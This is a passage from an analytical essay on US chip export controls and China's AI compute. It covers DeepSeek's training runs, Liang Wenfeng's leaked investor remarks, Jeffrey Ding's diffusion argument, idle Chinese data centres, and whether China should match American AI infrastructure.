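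The ratio also matters less if a good enough model is worth nearly as much as the leading one. A company that wants software to answer routine customer questions doesn't need the best model, and a threefold gain in efficiency makes an adequate one attainable however many chips the Americans have. But running a model for all its users also takes compute. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically spend 60% to 80% of their compute on this, so they expected the export controls to do more harm to China's AI industry as a whole than to any single training run.

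DeepSeek soon ran into that problem. Its service suffered outages in early 2025, and it temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thought a lack of chips was far more likely. By the middle of the year, DeepSeek was still rationing its chips. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) found that it made users wait many seconds for the first word of an answer and then produced only about 25 tokens a second. It processed requests in very large batches, which lowers costs but slows responses. Its share of the traffic to its own models kept falling, while use of the same models on other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release. Zhou and colleagues read this as a choice to save chips for research, though a company with plenty of chips wouldn't have to make that choice.

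### Did the controls make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took the opposite view within days of the R1 release. It argued that American engineers with easy access to chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineers must do so to succeed. The controls might therefore be speeding up China's progress. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, went further and called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the restrictions.

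In his CSIS paper, Gregory Allen partly agrees, accepting that DeepSeek chose methods that suited the chips it could get. But he replies that every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to save compute, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with it before the controls existed. He also thinks China might already have been ahead if it had had unrestricted access to chips. Finally, he argues that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so those it didn't sell to China went to other customers, most of them American.

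The point about Nvidia's other customers is a good reason to expect the controls to help the United States, but it doesn't refute Zhang's claim about innovation. Nobody can test what China would have done with unrestricted chips. The claim that companies were saving compute anyway is easier to check, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave some of the evidence in a July 2024 interview.

According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that multi-head latent attention began when a young researcher studied how attention methods were developing and wanted to design an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Liang cited limited resources as a reason to study new designs, so scarcity played some part. But he also estimated that the best Chinese methods needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed half of that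 gap to model design and training, and half to poorer use of data. CSIS appears to attribute the gap to weaker chips, but Liang was comparing methods. If he was right, nearly two years of export controls hadn't made Chinese laboratories more efficient than American ones.

Heim and Huang add that developing more efficient methods can itself require many chips, because researchers find these methods by trial and error. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the controls began. Heim and Huang also argue that V3 came too early to test the policy. DeepSeek trained it on chips that Washington didn't ban until October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled before then.

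### How the 2025 predictions held up

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. A standard approximation, which Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, applies to other Chinese models, puts the number of operations in a training run at six times the active parameters times the training tokens. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The larger version of V4 used 49 billion and 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report:

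V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

V4: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek had again made its methods more efficient. With a million tokens of text in memory, V4 needs only 27% as much computation per token as the model before it. Yet DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V4 as V3, much as CSIS and SemiAnalysis had predicted companies would. V4 still trailed the best American models in reasoning, by about three to six months according to its technical report. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) described the gap as feeling wider.

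Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had, while ChinaTalk concluded that it had still used Nvidia's. Both could be partly right, because training has several stages. Huawei reportedly allocated 16,000 Ascend chips to DeepSeek, which Cunningham finds could plausibly handle its current users and much of the later training. He finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the first and most expensive stage. At the launch, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests the larger V4 could handle, and that the price should fall a lot once Huawei's new systems arrived.

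The best evidence that Chinese chips can train a large model comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham considers the account technically feasible and estimates that the training took about 10²⁵ operations, almost the same as V4. LongCat performs well below the leading models, but a shortage of Nvidia chips evidently didn't stop Meituan from training at that scale.

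Liang's view became public in July 2026, when a transcript of a May meeting with investors leaked. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the transcript, and Fortune (2026) noted that Bloomberg hadn't verified it. However, an institutional investor in DeepSeek told a Chinese business daily that it was genuine (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Liang was asking for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

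In the transcript, Liang blames the gap with the United States almost entirely on computing resources and says a lack of compute stops DeepSeek from training larger models. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) agrees that compute is the constraint. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If so, it would have had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year, well below the 24,500 H100e that SemiAnalysis's estimate implied for early 2025. Either SemiAnalysis counted too many or Liang left some out. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang also told investors DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

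Money has become a problem too. In 2024 Liang said it had never been one, but two years later he told investors that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan (7.4 billion dollars) it was raising. He thought such a model would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. Cunningham finds that it takes about four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's for running models, but eight to ten for training. At that rate DeepSeek would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips, more than all the 950DTs (the version with high-bandwidth memory) that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek could use fewer if it trained for longer.

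Liang's remarks on prices support only part of the Jevons argument. He said DeepSeek had stopped cutting prices because everyone could already afford the service, so further cuts would hardly increase use. But he also said lower costs let DeepSeek train larger models with the same chips. At DeepSeek, at least, better efficiency raises demand for compute mainly through training.

He also said that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had got there with about a twentieth of their compute. Part of that saving comes from being late. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three or four a year, a developer that reaches the same level 18 months later needs only a fifth to an eighth as much. Liang's figures are loose, and 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) also quotes him putting the delay at two years. Over two years, that trend alone would cut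 the compute needed to between a ninth and a sixteenth, which leaves much less of the saving to attribute to DeepSeek's own methods.

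## Should China try to match the American projects?

Liang wants more chips for DeepSeek, but Western analysts seldom say directly whether China as a country should build on the American scale. Most of them forecast what Beijing will do or advise Washington, so readers have to infer any advice for Beijing from arguments meant for Americans. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), by Jeffrey Ding, proposes a national strategy for the United States. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* describes five AI races and what the American government needs to do to win them.

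### Ding's case for diffusion

Ding argues that a country gains power by spreading a technology through its economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. He considers AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It keeps improving, has uses in most industries and needs other inventions to reach its full effect. Such a technology raises a country's productivity only once ordinary businesses use it, which takes decades. The speed of adoption depends largely on skills. A country needs many engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular business, and close links between universities and industry. The country that spreads the technology best grows faster for longer, and its growth eventually supports its military and diplomatic power.

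Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it spread machines across many industries, helped by institutes that taught mechanics at night. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools through its factories and pulled ahead in productivity. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate this evidence with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

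David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that Japan was too small to overtake the United States anyway. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it can match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65%. This shows that Japan was a serious rival, but Kang's point that China has more room to grow still stands. Daniel Drezner complains that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, which makes the theory less useful for setting policy than for explaining the past.

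Ding finds that China has a "diffusion deficit". In testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) divided the measures in a global innovation index into those of invention and those of diffusion. China's average rank on the invention measures, such as the quality of the top universities, was 13.8, close to the American 11.9. Its average rank on the diffusion measures was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. American firms were also more than twice as likely as Chinese firms to use cloud computing in 2018. These figures are old for a fast-changing economy, but Ding told the bank UBS in June 2026 that China still trailed significantly in cloud use and basic digital record-keeping.

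The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) concludes the opposite, that China may already be years ahead in deployment, citing its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Some of that deployment was shallow. In early 2025 many Chinese hospitals and local governments announced that they were using DeepSeek, often on an "all-in-one machine", a server sold with the model already installed. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding's translation of an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that the boom in these machines lasted about four months. Some ran only smaller, weaker versions of the model, many buyers mainly wanted publicity, and others lacked the skills to maintain the machines. Those failures fit Ding's theory well, but they are weak evidence about factories and ports, where China has much more experience with automation.

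Ding contrasts his "diffusion marathon" with a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human work. Many people in American national security believe the winner of that sprint will gain a permanent lead within a few years. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding points out that electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

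He told UBS that Chinese AI companies invest less than American ones because they lack chips and money and, "perhaps most importantly", because Chinese businesses are less willing to pay for AI. He also thinks many of the largest American data centres may not pay off soon for their owners, though he expects AI to raise productivity in the long run. He doesn't tell China to build fewer data centres, but if he is right about demand, China would gain more at present from training engineers and digitising small firms than from a giant cluster that few customers would pay to use.

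### Widespread use needs compute too

Diffusion still requires compute, because every business that uses AI needs chips to run it. Jordan Schneider, the editor of ChinaTalk, argues in its July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi* that a country without enough compute to serve models widely is at a "significant structural disadvantage", even if its laboratories keep up with the best. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, he adds that serving a model at scale takes far more compute than training it.

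A rough calculation shows how large the disadvantage could be. By Epoch's count, the United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China, for a quarter as many people:

7 × 4 = 28 times as much per person

American data centres serve customers worldwide, so the real difference in what each person can use is smaller. But China would need much more compute to give its people and businesses the same access to AI that Americans have.

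In the debate with Drezner and colleagues, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign technology might hold diffusion back. Ding's historical cases don't test this well, because American factories could buy machine tools from American makers, and export licences didn't limit the supply. In 2026, dependence on foreign technology clearly did hold diffusion back for the heaviest users of chips in China, such as DeepSeek and Tencent.

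China can have both weak demand for AI and a shortage of chips, since some customers, such as small manufacturers, won't pay for a subscription, while others, such as internet companies, can't get enough processors. If Ding's advice worked, better-trained engineers would find more uses for AI, and China would need more inference capacity.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

A government that expected AGI within a few years would have a strong reason to match Stargate, regardless of demand from ordinary businesses. In early 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether Beijing thinks this way.

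The Believer's best evidence came from companies. Alibaba had promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its capital spending over the previous decade, and its chief executive called AGI the company's "ultimate goal". Liang and the founders of several start-ups said much the same. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had mentioned AGI in 2023, and DeepSeek's success had won Liang meetings with Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang. The Believer argued that Chinese companies weren't building clusters of 100,000 chips because they couldn't get the chips.

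The Skeptic replied that the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, had explained it that way soon after the Politburo meeting. The industry ministry did fund "AGI" projects, but it grouped them with the metaverse, and the data centres it planned had only 1,024 chips each, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The Skeptic also said that China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but had scattered them across small sites because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

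ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but warned that this could change if the state or big investors began concentrating resources. Since then, the Believer's case about the companies has grown stronger. Alibaba spent at an annual rate of about 200 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, well above the 127 billion a year it had promised. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus holds about 113,000 AI chips, though perhaps not in a single cluster. The Skeptic's argument about a million chips was also weaker than it seemed, because a count of chips ignores how powerful they are.

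The Skeptic still looks right about the government. The planning agency's draft for a national computing network would pool resources more than before, and Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Politburo held a study session on AGI in 2026. But Beijing has also kept Nvidia's H200 chips in Hong Kong while Chinese companies are short of chips, and a government in a sprint would have let them in. In *Kimi and Xi*, Schneider attributes the decision to Beijing's longer timelines, arguing that leaders who regard AI as a normal technology can accept a few years of shortages while Chinese chipmakers improve. He thinks they could change their minds quickly if a Chinese model frightened them, as the Trump administration did in April 2026 after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

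### The races China prefers

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to achieve AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same case at greater length. Chinese companies compete to make models efficient, get people to adopt them and build AI into physical machines.

Most Chinese laboratories release their models free for anyone to download and modify, which makes them easier to adopt. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The Chinese robot maker Unitree says it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese robotaxi companies are expanding abroad. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving technology and in the models that control robots, but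 may struggle to manufacture on the same scale as Chinese ones.

The government's "AI+" policy is the clearest evidence that Beijing shares these priorities. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, health care, transport and government. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the policy aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by the end of the decade. These targets cover the use of AI and don't specify the size of models or data centres. Rhodium calls them vague and hard to measure, and Ding would probably distrust them too. He told UBS that surveys in which 90% of businesses say they use AI are close to meaningless, and he prefers to look at hiring and at how much text companies process with AI models.

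China might still build on the American scale if it could. Chan attributes the strategy partly to the shortage of chips and capital, and a country that can't win on scale has good reason to compete in other ways. The free models also spread without Chinese compute, because foreign users mostly run them on their own or rented servers. Exporting them therefore costs their makers little, but it also brings in little income. But Chinese factories and offices need chips they can use in China, so AI+ is itself a reason to build more capacity.

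### What the idle data centres show

The best-known argument against more state-led building is that much of what China has already built is unused. *MIT Technology Review*, an American magazine, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of China's new computing capacity was unused. It took the figure from the Chinese news outlets Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, also cites reports of unused centres as a sign that Beijing isn't preparing for an AGI breakthrough.

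"Up to 80%" is a maximum from press reports and is unlikely to describe the whole country, though individual sites could easily have been that empty. As a national average, it would mean that about 800,000 of the million or so chips China added in 2024 were idle just as DeepSeek's service was failing under heavy use. By contrast, companies were using about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger district, according to Epoch. But a rack can be in use while its chips are mostly idle, and a district with a major Huawei campus probably has higher usage than most.

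The Leiphone review in ChinAI helps explain how companies could build centres that had no customers. Some listed companies announced computing projects mainly to raise their share price. A manager at a leasing company told Leiphone that many of these companies never meant to run a computing business. In another scheme, cloud providers divided a project among themselves, and one that did 20% of the work could report all the revenue. Leiphone found that the frenzy was fading and that the industry was slowly getting rid of the frauds.

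Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the chipmaker SMIC, gave a similar warning in February 2026. He said companies wanted to build ten years' worth of data centres in one or two years without fully thinking through what the centres would do. SMIC profits when companies build data centres, so Zhao had little to gain from the warning.

China can have idle centres and a chip shortage at the same time because one AI chip can't always replace another. Moving software written for Nvidia's chips to another maker's takes a lot of work, and older or weaker chips may not run the newest models well. Remote provinces have cheap land and power, but their distance from the coastal cities slows responses to users there. The problem is worse when chips belong to hundreds of local governments and companies. A hundred centres with 1,024 chips each would together have almost as many as Horinger, but no single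 one could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in the same time.

Small centres are much more useful for inference. According to *Kimi and Xi*, it takes about a dozen chips to run Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July 2026. A centre with 1,024 suitable chips could run about 85 copies and send each user's request to whichever was free. The government's plan to join scattered sites into one network is therefore more sensible than it may look from the United States, where the biggest projects put their chips on single campuses. The network would help with badly placed or badly managed chips, but not with unsuitable ones. The idle centres are therefore a good argument against letting every province build its own, but a much weaker one against buying good chips for companies that already have customers.

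### The case for matching

China's two main reasons to want American levels of compute are to train better models and to let more people use them. These advantages may compound, because a company that can serve many customers earns money to develop its next model, while one that gives its models away or can't serve everyone has to rely on investors or the state.

Schneider thinks the ratio of compute matters more in the long run than the gap between the best models. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that good ideas and data spread between countries, and that developers can copy or steal a model but can't copy the chips needed to run it for millions of people. He puts the rest of the world's compute at 10 to 13 times China's and expects that ratio to last for five years, because analysts can count the factories and machines that will make the chips. Epoch's October 2026 figures imply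 a similar ratio, about nine to one. Schneider writes in *Kimi and Xi* that even if Chinese models were just as good, the rest of the world could have ten times as many AI agents working on inventions and productivity.

His colleague Aqib Zakaria objects in the same discussion that if compute matters so much, the gap between Chinese and American models should be growing, and it isn't growing much. Schneider estimates that after ChatGPT's release the gap fell from 18 months to nine, rose to 12, and then fell to perhaps six by July 2026. Part of China's success may be explained by distillation and by renting chips abroad, which Washington has been restricting. Schneider replies that China can follow closely with far less compute, but that this is different from profiting from AI.

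The case for matching would be much stronger if AI began to do most AI research. Zakaria suggests that models could then improve almost continuously. Extra compute would let a country run more automated researchers, whose discoveries would make its remaining compute more useful, and a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing as others copied it. Ding's view of the competition as a decades-long marathon would fit those conditions poorly. Ding also told the Senate in 2023 that his theory applies mainly to economic growth and less to military power. A government worried about AI in cyberwarfare could reasonably want its own large clusters even if they never paid for themselves.

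But a Chinese Stargate would not be a good use of money now on either view of the future. If AGI is a few years away, China can't make enough chips in time, and its quickest way to add compute would be to accept the H200s in Hong Kong. If AI takes decades to change the economy, China can wait for better chips of its own and spend more on skills in the meantime. Beijing's present policy makes sense only in the second case, and its main danger is that AGI does arrive within a few years.

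Rhodium Group warns against judging the whole AI contest by chips, cloud computing and models, where the United States is strongest. It divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials to finished applications, and finds that only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in all of them. China already dominates the supply of magnets, batteries and important minerals, which American makers of robots and autonomous vehicles need. It could therefore slow the spread of AI in the United States without building large data centres.

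Rhodium accepts that the chip shortage limits China's data centres, but on this wider view China could profit a great deal from AI by selling machines that use it, even while remaining well behind in compute. That depends on foreign buyers, and Rhodium thinks the United States and its allies might agree on security standards that keep Chinese connected devices out of their markets. China's factories would then have far more capacity than they could use.
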